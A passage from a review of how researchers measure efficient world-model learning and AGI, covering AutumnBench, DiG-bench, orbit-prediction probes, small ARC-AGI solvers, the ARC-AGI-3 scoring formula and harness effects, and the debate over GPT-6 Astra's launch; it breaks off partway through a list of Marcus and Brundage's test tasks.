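After choosing streams or games, evaluators must still find out what a learner discovered in them. Code length only works for systems that give a probability to every possible next observation, which people and most AI agents don't do. Researchers have therefore looked for other signs that a system has built a model of its environment. Evaluators also have to decide whether to count a system's past training among the resources it used.

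### Explore first, answer later

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes WorldTest, the two-phase procedure behind AutumnBench. The player first explores a small world without a score, resetting it at will, and then gets a task that depends on how that world works. The researchers compare understanding the world to knowing your own kitchen, which lets a cook guess how the food in a covered pot is cooking, notice that someone has moved the knives, and plan a meal.

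AutumnBench applies this procedure to 43 worlds made of coloured grid cells, including simple video games, a simulation of growing plants and the strategy game Nim. Each world has three tasks:

- Prediction: the player watches a sequence with parts hidden, and chooses the correct content of the last frame from six options.
- Change detection: one rule changes partway through, and the player has to report the earliest moment at which the world behaves differently. A late answer earns partial credit and a premature one earns nothing.
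- Planning: the player has to bring part of the grid into a target arrangement.

The score depends only on what the player does in the second phase, so the same test works for a person, a neural network or a hand-written program.

Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five AI models from 2025. People scored 90.2%, and the best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 27.5%. Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model they added later, scored 39.9% overall, with 55.8% on planning and 19.8% on change detection. Much stronger models have come out since, so the gap may now be smaller.

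Twenty people attempted each problem, and Warrier and colleagues used the 80th percentile of their scores as the human score. If five of the 20 solved each problem and the other 15 failed, the average person would score 25%, but this composite "human" would score 100%. The researchers chose the 80th percentile because many online participants seemed not to be trying. That is a good reason not to use the plain average, but the models got one attempt at each problem and no such correction.

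People and models also explored the worlds differently. About an eighth of people's actions were resets, and another eighth were deliberate pauses to see what the world would do by itself. Resets and pauses together made up less than 7% of each model's actions, and Claude 4 Sonnet never reset 31 of the worlds. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had just done, as an experimenter would to check a result. They also triggered 92.5% of the worlds' rules while exploring, compared with 69% to 83% for the original five models. Warrier and colleagues acknowledge that these differences don't prove that better experiments caused the better scores.

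As a measure of efficient induction, AutumnBench has two gaps. Its scoring doesn't penalize exploration, so a player that needs ten thousand actions to understand a world can score as highly as one that needs fifty. Testers could fix this by counting actions. The other gap is that success requires using a model of the world as well as finding one. Warrier and colleagues gave one program the true rules of every world, and it still did significantly worse than people on all three kinds of task. A low score therefore doesn't show that a system failed to work out the rules.

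### Giving away the rules

Running a test again with the rules supplied is a simple way to separate finding the rules from using them. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) does this with 70 games played on short strings of text. Players start without knowing the rules or how to win. In one game, lilies grow only on the graves of roses, and in another, knaves start telling the truth once knights outnumber them. Each game had at least one player who beat it on the first attempt, although the players were mostly keen puzzle-solvers and some played for over an hour.

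Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 of the 70 games. When the researchers gave it the rules, but no advice on strategy, it won 69 and almost stopped using the games' "creative mode", a sandbox for experiments. This is strong evidence that Gemini usually lost because it hadn't worked out the rules. Any benchmark whose designers can write down the rules could include the same comparison.

The best model in the original study, Claude Opus 5, won 50 games. A benchmark score depends on the harness as well as the model, however. In *Schema*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) later tested GPT-6 Astra on the 21 public games. At its highest reasoning effort, it won 19 in a basic harness and all 21 in Schema, a harness in which the model writes its theory of the game as a program. Schema checks this program against every past move and reports wrong predictions. It also uses the program to search for plans,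 and stops a plan as soon as the real game differs from the program's prediction. At medium effort the harness made a much bigger difference, raising GPT-6 Astra's wins from 11 to 19 and cutting the lives it lost from 96 to 34.

Writing the theory as a program also lets testers inspect it. In one game from ARC-AGI-3, the final program reproduced 99.6% of the moves the system had recorded. A program that merely stored the whole history would score 100%, so the program's length matters too. Even a correct program is not enough for efficient play. In another game, a model whose program had passed all 252 checks took 233 actions to finish a level when it had to plan by hand, and 65 when it had Schema's planning tools.

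### Kepler, Newton and a neural network

Most neural networks don't write down their theories, so researchers have to infer them from the networks' behaviour. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 20 billion tokens of simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the next positions in unfamiliar solar systems almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect). Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits very well by treating them as ellipses, but Isaac Newton's laws explained the ellipses and applied to many other problems. The researchers wanted to know whether the network had learned anything like Newton's laws.

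Their method, the inductive-bias probe, is to train the network on many small new tasks and examine how it generalises. In one of their simpler examples, a counter starts on the first square of a row and moves along it. "Right, right, left" and "stay, right, stay" both leave it on the second square. The researchers label each square 0 or 1 at random, then train the network on a few sequences of moves to predict the label of the square where each sequence ends. A network that keeps track of the counter's position should give those two sequences the same label. It should also usually distinguish sequences that end on different squares.

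For orbits, the equivalent of the square is the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which determine what happens next under Newton's laws. The network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in similar ones. Vafa and colleagues also trained it to predict gravitational forces, then searched for a formula that summarised its answers. They found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. According to one of them, the force depended only on a single mass:

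F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁))

This formula ignores distance altogether. The same search recovered the correct law from a comparison model that had access to the true states.

Networks trained on the board game Othello had a similar weakness. Their preferred moves were legal about 90% of the time, but they tended to confuse different boards that allowed the same next moves. A network that confuses such boards can still predict a legal move, but it can't reliably count the pieces. Networks that did better on the probe also learned new tasks about the board more successfully, so the probe seems to measure something useful.

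The network failed on orbits partly because of how the researchers had presented the data. They had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network had to learn from scratch which bins were next to each other. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that it had learned only a rough map of space, which made it hard to calculate a distance, let alone a force. They trained new networks on numerical coordinates instead of bins, with noise added so that the networks would learn to cope with small errors.

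Liu and colleagues then varied how many past positions a network was given. With only the last two, they could read the gravitational force from the network's internal activity almost exactly (R² of 0.999). With 100, they could read the force less accurately (about 0.9), but could read the dimensions of the ellipse almost exactly (0.998). The first network had learned something like Newton's theory, and the second something like Kepler's. They didn't repeat the inductive-bias probe, so they haven't shown that their Newtonian network would pass it.

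The Keplerian network predicted orbits better than the Newtonian one, because fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to noise than working from two points. A test based on code length would therefore rank Kepler above Newton on these data. That seems right if the networks will only have to predict more undisturbed orbits. Ellipses would be much less useful if a spacecraft fired its engine or two large planets passed close together, so testers who want to reward Newton's theory have to include cases like these. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian network would do better in unfamiliar situations, but they didn't test this. They also gave that network a short memory because they already knew that Newton's laws require only two recent positions, so part of the discovery came from them rather than from the network's training.

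### Learning from one puzzle

Several small systems show how much a learner can do with very little data. *First Steps of an Approach to the ARC Challenge* (2021) applied the minimum description length principle to Chollet's puzzles, and Liao and Gu later used the same principle to train a neural network in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025). Their system, CompressARC, starts with random settings for each puzzle and trains only on that puzzle's example pairs and the grid it has to transform, without the answer.

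CompressARC's network turns random noise into a complete puzzle, including a guess at the missing grid. Training minimises an estimate of the bits needed to specify the noise, plus the bits needed to correct the network's mistakes on the known grids. It doesn't penalise anything the network puts in the missing grid. If reproducing the known grids takes the fewest bits when the network learns their rule, it will usually apply the same rule to the missing one.

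With only 76,000 parameters, CompressARC solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, the original version of the test, taking about 20 minutes on each. A standard image-processing network trained on the same examples solved 0.75%. Compression alone does not explain this result, because Liao and Gu designed their network specially for these puzzles. For example, swapping the colours or rotating the grids in its input changes its output in the same way. They also used the training puzzles to refine the design, so the design draws on many puzzles even though the network learned from only one at a time.

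CompressARC came third in the 2025 ARC Prize paper awards. The winner was the Tiny Recursive Model, a two-layer network with 7 million parameters described in *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025). It solved 45% of ARC-AGI-1 and 8% of the harder ARC-AGI-2. The network keeps a draft answer and working notes. It revises the notes several times, uses them to revise the answer, and repeats the cycle. An earlier model used separate networks to revise the notes and the answer, with 27 million parameters in total, and scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1 (*Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid*, 2026).

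The recursion may not be essential. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer that nearly matched the Tiny Recursive Model without recursion, after an hour and a half on one graphics card. It also solved 7% of ARC-AGI-2. When Vakde trained it on each puzzle separately, its ARC-AGI-1 score fell to 20%, the same as CompressARC's, so more than half of its score depended on learning from many puzzles at once. Vakde also disputes the Tiny Recursive Model's stated size, because training also adjusts more than 100 million numbers in that model's embeddings, which any measure of description length would have to include.

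AlexNot, by Case and Danger, scored 13.33% on ARC-AGI-2, higher than all of these small networks, without using a neural network itself. ARC Prize reports a score of about 4% for CompressARC. AlexNot repeatedly changes short programs and keeps the programs that compress a puzzle best. Hand-written pattern-matchers based on core knowledge guide its search. Combined with NVARC, the neural system that won the 2025 contest, it reached 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard, which suggests that the two solve somewhat different puzzles.

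AlexNot needs so little data partly because people supplied useful ideas in advance. Case and Danger also say that Claude models helped with the code and research, so some of AlexNot's built-in knowledge may have come from a system trained on much of the internet. In a more extreme example, Liao and Gu report that a brute-force search through possible rules solved 40% of a private set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with no training data. Counting only training data would make that program look like a very efficient learner.

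### Three ways of counting

Comparing these small systems with large pretrained ones is even harder. Liao and Gu cite a score of 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 for a system based on a language model, and Vakde says language models have since saturated both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. How language models rank against CompressARC and Vakde's transformer depends on what evaluators count.

If only the examples in the puzzle being solved count as data, all three systems have the same data, and the language model ranks first because it has the highest score.

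Ranking the systems instead by the total training data each needs to solve 20% of the puzzles puts CompressARC first, because it trains only on the puzzle it is solving. The main version of Vakde's transformer trains on about 1,000 puzzles, and the language model trained on a large part of the internet.

Ranking the systems by computation changes the order again and puts the language model last by far. At 20 minutes each, CompressARC would need about 133 hours for the 400 evaluation puzzles. Vakde's transformer took an hour and a half in total, including training, which is about 90 times less. Vakde used a faster graphics card, but nowhere near fast enough to explain that difference.

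| What counts | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data in the current puzzle | Language model | Vakde's transformer | CompressARC |
| All training data | CompressARC | Vakde's transformer | Language model |
| All data and computation, if machine time matters most | Vakde's transformer | CompressARC | Language model |

The last row needs its qualification because CompressARC uses less data and Vakde's transformer uses less machine time, so someone has to decide how much data an hour of machine time is worth. Which method takes less time also depends on the number of puzzles. For one puzzle, CompressARC would take 20 minutes, while Vakde's transformer would still need most of its 90 minutes of training. If the cards were equally fast, the transformer would be faster only for five or more puzzles.

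The same arithmetic applies to pretraining. If a model costs $1 billion to train and performs 100 billion tasks, training adds one cent to the cost of each task. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 Leaderboard* plots scores against cost per task, and Vakde objects that these costs leave out pretraining. Leaving out pretraining makes sense for a customer who wants to know the cost of the next puzzle, but not for a researcher comparing learning methods.

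Systems can use very different amounts of reasoning to answer the same question. *ARC Prize 2025* describes a puzzle on which Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens and Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000, about 1,400 times as many. A measure based only on the amount of training data would not include this difference.

### Schooling and evolution

People are the usual standard for efficient learning, but it is unclear which of the resources they use should be counted. If only the examples in each puzzle are counted, people do very well. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* reports that one person solved 98 of 100 private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. It also argues that the official human score of 100% on ARC-AGI-2 is misleading and that about 53% would be fair, so people's lead depends partly on which people are tested.

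Adults also bring years of experience to a puzzle. Someone who hears or reads 20,000 words a day for 20 years takes in about 150 million words, while large language models typically train on trillions. By that count people are thousands of times more efficient, but the count leaves out everything they have seen and touched, and many of those experiences are relevant to puzzles about moving objects.

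Chollet's formula counts the relevant information a learner starts with, not the work that went into producing it. People would look extremely inefficient if it counted the hundreds of millions of years and vast number of lives that evolution took. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of 2 bits each, so it can hold at most about 750 megabytes. By this measure evolution gives people a fairly small head start, while the finished weights of a large language model can take up hundreds of gigabytes. Only part of either would be relevant to a given puzzle.

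Whether pretraining should count therefore depends on the claim. An employer who wants to know if a system can learn a new procedure in an afternoon has no more reason to hold its pretraining against it than to hold an applicant's schooling against them. Someone who claims to have found a better way to learn should count pretraining, because more training data can increase skill even when the learning method is no better. Efficient model induction is a goal for machine learning methods, so there is a strong case for counting pretraining when measuring it.

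Leaving pretraining out is also risky when the test may not be new to the system. Vakde points out that the answers to the public ARC puzzles are on the internet, where language models can train on them. He would give pretrained systems a separate chart and ban synthetic puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, so those tests would measure how much a system can learn from a small, fixed set of examples. This would make comparisons between small systems much fairer. Evaluators would still have to decide how to treat a system like AlexNot, whose most useful knowledge was never in the training data.

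## Whether high scores show efficient learning: results on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is the most complete attempt so far to score learning efficiency. The ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026 with 135 turn-based games that come without instructions. No leading model scored above 1% at launch, but by December one had scored 100%. The rise came partly from better models and partly from changes in how much the software around them let them remember.

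### Games without instructions

Each game shows the player a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The controls are some combination of five keys, an undo button and clicking on a cell. The player has to find out what the controls do and how to win. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the games test exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning. For example, a player might press each key to see what moves, work out that a block slides until it hits a wall, guess that the block belongs in an outline of the same shape, and find a series of slides that gets it there.

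The games require only the core knowledge behind Chollet's earlier puzzles, so they contain no numbers, letters or pictures of familiar things such as keys. Each game opens with an easy tutorial level, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far. The designers considered a game too similar to another if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions joined together. They also wanted random play to solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, but they allowed tutorials to be easier. For example, random play solves the first level of the game ls20 once in 355 tries.

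Anyone can play 25 of the games. ARC Prize uses another 55, the "semi-private" set, to test commercial models over the internet, and keeps the last 55 for its annual contest.

Members of the public tried the games at a testing centre in San Francisco, usually about ten people per game. They earned roughly $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two people completed every level on their first encounter with it. Its claim that people can solve 100% of the games refers to this standard and doesn't imply that a typical person can. According to ARC Prize's figures for the 25 public games, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) succeeded. All ten people who played one game finished it, but only two of 14 finished another.

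### Counting actions

The score is called relative human action efficiency. An action is a move in the game, so thinking and running code cost nothing. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed it by how many actions they took, and uses the median as the human baseline. With an even number of people, it uses the slower of the middle two. If the baseline is h actions and the system takes a actions, then

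Level score = min(1.15, h / a)²

Suppose the baseline for a level is 24 actions. A system that finishes in 30 actions scores (24/30)² = 0.64, and one that finishes in 48 actions scores (24/48)² = 0.25. ARC Prize squares the ratio so that inefficient solutions score low. It also stops a run at five times the baseline, here 120 actions, when finishing the level would score only 0.04.

Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count for more. In a six-level game the weights add up to 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 21. A system that matches the baseline on five levels and takes twice as many actions on the sixth scores (15 + 6 × 0.25) / 21 = 79%. A system that never finishes the sixth level can't score more than 15/21 = 71%, however few actions it takes on the others. No game score can exceed 100%, and the total score is the average of the game scores.

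The formula and ARC Prize's description of it give different caps on a level's score. The formula caps the ratio at 1.15 before squaring it, so a level can earn at most 1.15² = 1.32. The report's text and ARC Prize's online documentation both give the maximum as 1.15. If a system earns the maximum on five levels and takes twice the baseline number of actions on the sixth, its score is (15 × 1.15 + 1.5) / 21 = 89% with the documented cap. With the printed formula, the score is 102%, which counts as 100%. Anyone checking a published score needs to know which version the scoring software uses.

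ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) dates the current scoring rules to 14 April. Before then, the baseline was the second-best human performance on each level, and no level could score above 1. ARC Prize changed the baseline because an unlucky early choice could ruin an otherwise excellent performance, and raised the cap because one poor level lowered the overall score too much. The changes raised scores by about half a percentage point, which is far too little to explain the later results.

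*momom2's Shortform* accuses ARC Prize of choosing its metric to guarantee high scores for people and penalize any system that does worse. This is partly right, because people who fail a level are left out of its baseline, whereas a machine that fails scores zero. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48%. But these choices make the test harder for machines, so they can't explain the high scores machines later achieved. The post's other complaint, that the cap hides how far a system exceeds people, has become more important as scores have risen.

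The score also mixes learning with carrying out what one has learned. Suppose a player who already knew the rules would need 18 actions on the level with a baseline of 24. The median person then uses 6 actions to learn the rules. A system that finishes in 20 actions uses 2, a third as many, but the ratio in the formula is only 24/20 = 1.2. ARC Prize estimates the shortest solution but doesn't use it in the score.

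### From under 1% to 100%

At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on the semi-private games, 0.5%, and xAI's Grok-4.20 scored 0.1%. Progress was slow at first, and two later models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, still scored below 1%. ARC Prize analysed 160 runs by these two models and found three recurring reasoning errors, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*.

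Much simpler programs had done better in a preview contest in 2025, although on only three hidden games. The winner, StochasticGoose, scored 12.58% with a small network that learned to predict which actions would change the picture. It searched widely and could find a winning combination by chance, without understanding the game.

The table shows how the leading models' scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose during 2026. The December results come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and the September ones from ARC Prize.

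| Model | When | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that many news stories compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. In the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, still an eightfold rise in about two months.

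### What each harness preserves

In the standard harness, a model can see its past moves and any visible notes it wrote, but its private reasoning disappears after every action. The provider adapter uses memory features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, these features keep the private reasoning from one move to the next and summarise the conversation when it grows too long, which OpenAI calls compaction.

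OpenAI had argued for these features in July. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders report that GPT-5.6 Sol kept having to work out each game afresh because the harness did not preserve its reasoning. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so the model lost early observations. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI benefits from a higher score, but it did not change the model, and ARC Prize later found a large harness effect with Astra too.

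ARC Prize keeps a common harness so that people can compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and because it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with as little help as this harness gives. A more elaborate harness may also contain its designers' knowledge of the games. To show this, ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

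ARC Prize's other example is less convincing. A harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but left it at 0% on another game. ARC Prize takes this as clear evidence that custom harnesses don't carry over to unseen games. But it also reports that researchers had built their harnesses around three games, and neither of these two was among them. The harness therefore seems to have carried over to one new game but not the other.

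Chollet has since ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepted general settings that every customer can use, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He concedes that letting companies use different settings creates "a potential parity issue", which he can accept if they report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses and labels them clearly.

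Harnesses made for the games had already reached very high scores on the public set. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports that Sol scored 85.1% in a harness with a persistent memory and a programming environment. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues report 95.35% for the same model in Schema, their program-writing harness. They used more reasoning to rerun games that scored below 80 and kept the better result, which slightly inflates the total. By the end of July, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* listed one system that scored 100% on the public games for $2,986 and another that scored 99% for $400.

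But developers could study the public games while building these systems. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) describes one such system and acknowledges that only results on the private games can show whether its tools are general or have indirectly adapted to the public games.

### Astra's notes

In the standard harness, a model's notes are its only record of its earlier thinking. ARC Prize found that Astra wrote them in an unusually compact shorthand that it made up as it played. In a game with adjustable coloured mechanisms, it recorded a plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 stand for colours. It also listed the grid point to click for each operation. In another game, it wrote "P=(24,20), empty, facing west", where P is the player's position and "empty" means the player was carrying nothing.

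Astra also wrote programs when ARC Prize tested it in PRO-LONG, a harness that can run code. In one maze game, it began with a program for finding routes. It added another for combat when it met guards, and a third for patrol movements. A further program compared its predictions with what happened in the game.

This is good evidence that Astra was finding rules and not just remembering which moves had worked. Under the minimum description length principle, a good description is short and predicts what comes next. But ARC Prize chose these examples for their clarity, and a short note can be wrong. The program that checked the predictions is stronger evidence than the shorthand because it could have shown that the rules were wrong.

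PRO-LONG stores the full history of a game outside the model and lets the model search it with code, instead of keeping everything in view. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* cites research finding that PRO-LONG used 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens than Schema and another specialised harness with similar scores. In Strands Agents' own version, the model wrote 734 scripts over 25 games.

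### Small models without the internet

ARC Prize's annual contest is stricter, because entries must run offline on modest hardware. In June 2026, Tufa Labs led the ARC-AGI-3 track with The Duck, which used Qwen 3.6, an open model with 27 billion parameters. The model played by writing and running Python, and the harness kept discarding the oldest messages so that the model could play indefinitely. ARC Prize reports that Tufa Labs found the model played worse when given hand-made tools. The third-place system had elaborate components for proposing and choosing between actions, but its best run had them all switched off.

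Tufa Labs won the final contest in December with 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading entry, which scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard using one graphics card for nine hours. Its model used short sequences of actions to test guesses about a game. It kept confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files, which remained available after the earlier conversation no longer fit in the model's context.

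Frieder didn't train the model on the test games, so whatever it learned about their rules went into those files and the current conversation. But the system as a whole had plenty of preparation. Frieder compressed a large language model to fit on the card, and after six hours switched to a version trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices.

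These scores aren't directly comparable with those of the commercial models, because the contest uses different private games and allows systems built specially for them. They do show that a system can play these games fairly well without a frontier model. But no entry earned the $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3.

The contest also had a track for ARC-AGI-2, the set of static puzzles. The 2025 winner scored 24% at 20 cents per puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025*. In 2026 four teams passed 85%, and Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won with 91.25%. A smaller entry may be more interesting for research on learning from little data. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard.

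### Learning, practice or memory?

Taken at face value, the results show very efficient learning. GPT-6 Astra, run in the provider adapter at maximum reasoning effort, used on average 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected machines to need much more exploration than people, even when they won.

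People had less reason than models to save actions, however. The testers earned $5 for each game they finished and had 90 minutes, so it often made sense to press a key and see what happened. A model can think for as long as its budget allows before it acts, and the score counts only the actions. Some of Astra's advantage might come from thinking more per action, but not all of it can, because Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none".

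The advantage disappears if the score includes cost. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses, mostly for their time. It estimates that the energy a person's brain uses in a game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity. Astra used its experience of the games efficiently, but it was inefficient with computation compared with a person.

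High scores may also come from practice on similar games. The *ARC-AGI-3* report describes how developers can prepare a model for a family of puzzles without seeing the test. The model generates new puzzles of the same type, tries to solve them, and trains on the solutions that pass an automatic check. After millions of rounds, the model may have little left to work out when it takes the test.

ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with the first two versions of ARC, whether or not developers intended it. While solving an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched the numbers 3 and 6 to green and magenta. The prompt contained only numbers and didn't mention colours or ARC, so the model had probably learned this colour code from ARC data.

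The private ARC-AGI-3 games are harder to prepare for because their mechanics overlap little with those of the public games. ARC Prize also compares public and semi-private scores to look for overfitting, but it has given conflicting accounts of which set is harder. Its launch report describes the private games as significantly harder. In its current testing policy, ARC Prize Verified, it describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones and expects models to score higher on the semi-private set. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. Because it is unclear which set is harder, this gap could be due to practice on the public games or simply to those games being easier.

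Astra had the same weights in both harnesses, so any practice it had during training can't by itself explain the difference between 62.7% and 99.9%, though it could have contributed to both scores. Astra's success at DiG-bench's text games is some evidence that its skill isn't limited to coloured grids. A better test would use games in a completely new format, with a record of what each model had trained on.

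Memory matters a great deal, but the model does too. Constantin's headline goes too far in saying that the score came from a harness and not from the model. With preserved reasoning and compaction, Sol scored only 38.3% on the public games, while Astra, the better model, made much better use of similar features and solved nearly everything in the semi-private set.

It is also unclear which part of the adapter raised the score most. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra should have had little private reasoning to preserve, yet the adapter raised its score from 35.2% to 96.7%. This suggests that compaction, or some other difference in how the adapter handles the history, is very important. Testing the features separately would show how much each one contributes.

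The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because the human testers kept their memories between moves. The standard harness is better for comparing companies' models, though it partly tests how well a model takes notes. A model's weights don't change during these games, so anything it learns has to be stored in notes, preserved reasoning or some other record. With either harness, ARC-AGI-3 therefore measures the learning efficiency of a model together with its memory, not of the model alone, and any claim based on a score should name both the model and the memory.

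### The invention gap

ARC Prize said at launch that a perfect score would not prove that AGI had arrived, and repeated this when Astra nearly achieved one. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result, while the real world is more complicated and open-ended. ARC Prize's definition of AGI covers any skill a person can acquire, and the games don't show whether a system could acquire a surgeon's skills or a negotiator's. A test like this is better at ruling out AGI than at confirming it, because a system that can't learn simple games as efficiently as people do doesn't meet the definition.

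Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027 to test what it calls the "invention gap". The tasks should require new ideas, not just the application of known ones. ARC Prize thinks current systems can work through open problems exhaustively once somebody has formalised them. One of its examples is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. ARC Prize thinks this proof draws on the same abilities that ARC-AGI-3 tests, such as planning and exploration.

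Invention will be much harder to score than a game. If the designers know the answer to a task, a system can succeed by rediscovering it, and if they don't, somebody has to judge whether an unexpected answer is good. The designers will also have to decide what counts as a new idea, since many mathematicians would say that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis must contain several. The human baseline may also be a problem. ARC Prize found ordinary people who could finish its games in about eight minutes, but most people seldom invent anything, and those who do may take years.

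## What each definition says about the AI systems of late 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" (Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Three days later, Jensen Huang declared on X, without qualification, that AGI had arrived, and credited Astra, as reported in Roytburg's *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (2026). But Kahn's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (2026) reports that Huang had already said in March that AGI "has already been achieved", which would mean it predated Astra.

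Huang also had a commercial interest in the claim. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that Nvidia sold the chips that trained Astra and had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. That is a good reason to want a test that somebody else can run, though it doesn't make him wrong.

Reports differ even on which definition Brockman was using. AGI Society found that neither he nor Huang had specified one. The Next Web says he used the one in OpenAI's charter, which it gives as "systems generally smarter than humans". The charter itself refers to outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. A machine might be smarter than almost everybody but unable to do most jobs because it has no hands, so the two phrases could lead to different verdicts.

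In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, from just before the launch, Brockman recalled reading Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence when he was learning to program. Turing thought "intelligent" was too poorly defined to argue about, so he asked whether a judge could tell the machine from a person. Brockman admired Turing for replacing the question with a definite test, and he agreed with the interviewer's suggestion that the meaning of AGI was still unsettled too.

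### Astra and the tests researchers have proposed

A week after the launch, the AGI Society compared Astra against the tests and frameworks that researchers have proposed. These include Turing's imitation game, the coffee and employment tests, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's anytime test, and measures of how long a system can work without help. The Society concluded that no test of AGI is generally accepted.

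Astra's best result on the list is probably its 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, achieved with memory features that OpenAI designed. OpenAI reported lower scores on practical work: 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (a test of computer use), 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These scores are useful for comparing Astra with other models, but we can't tell whether 72.6% on computer use is a pass until someone sets a pass mark.

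The Society had no results from Astra for some of the older tests. Its entries for the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, in which a machine has to originate something that its designers can't explain by how they built it, rely on evidence from earlier GPT models. It is reasonable to assume that a newer model would do at least as well on most skills, but less so for passing as human, since training it to be a better assistant may have made it sound less like a person. Astra would need a robot to attempt the coffee test, and the Society adds that nobody has directly evaluated Astra on several other proposed dimensions of intelligence.

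The Society also warns against crediting one system with what several have done. Within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements, OpenAI disclosed a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model more capable than Astra found the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. The discovery itself is therefore not evidence that Astra is an AGI.

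Pooling several systems makes generality easy to achieve, as with MIRI's "Kludge AI", which is assembled from narrow programs. An employer who can buy several systems may not care which one does which job, but Huang's claim was about one system, Astra.

### Eight tasks out of ten

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of generative AI, had a test ready. On 30 December 2024 he made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and was much more optimistic about AI progress. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks and agree that success at eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. They describe the tasks as running from the abilities of ordinary adults to those of the most accomplished people:

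- Ordinary adults: follow a new film well enough to know when to laugh; answer questions about a new novel; write brief biographies and obituaries without inventing anything; learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours.
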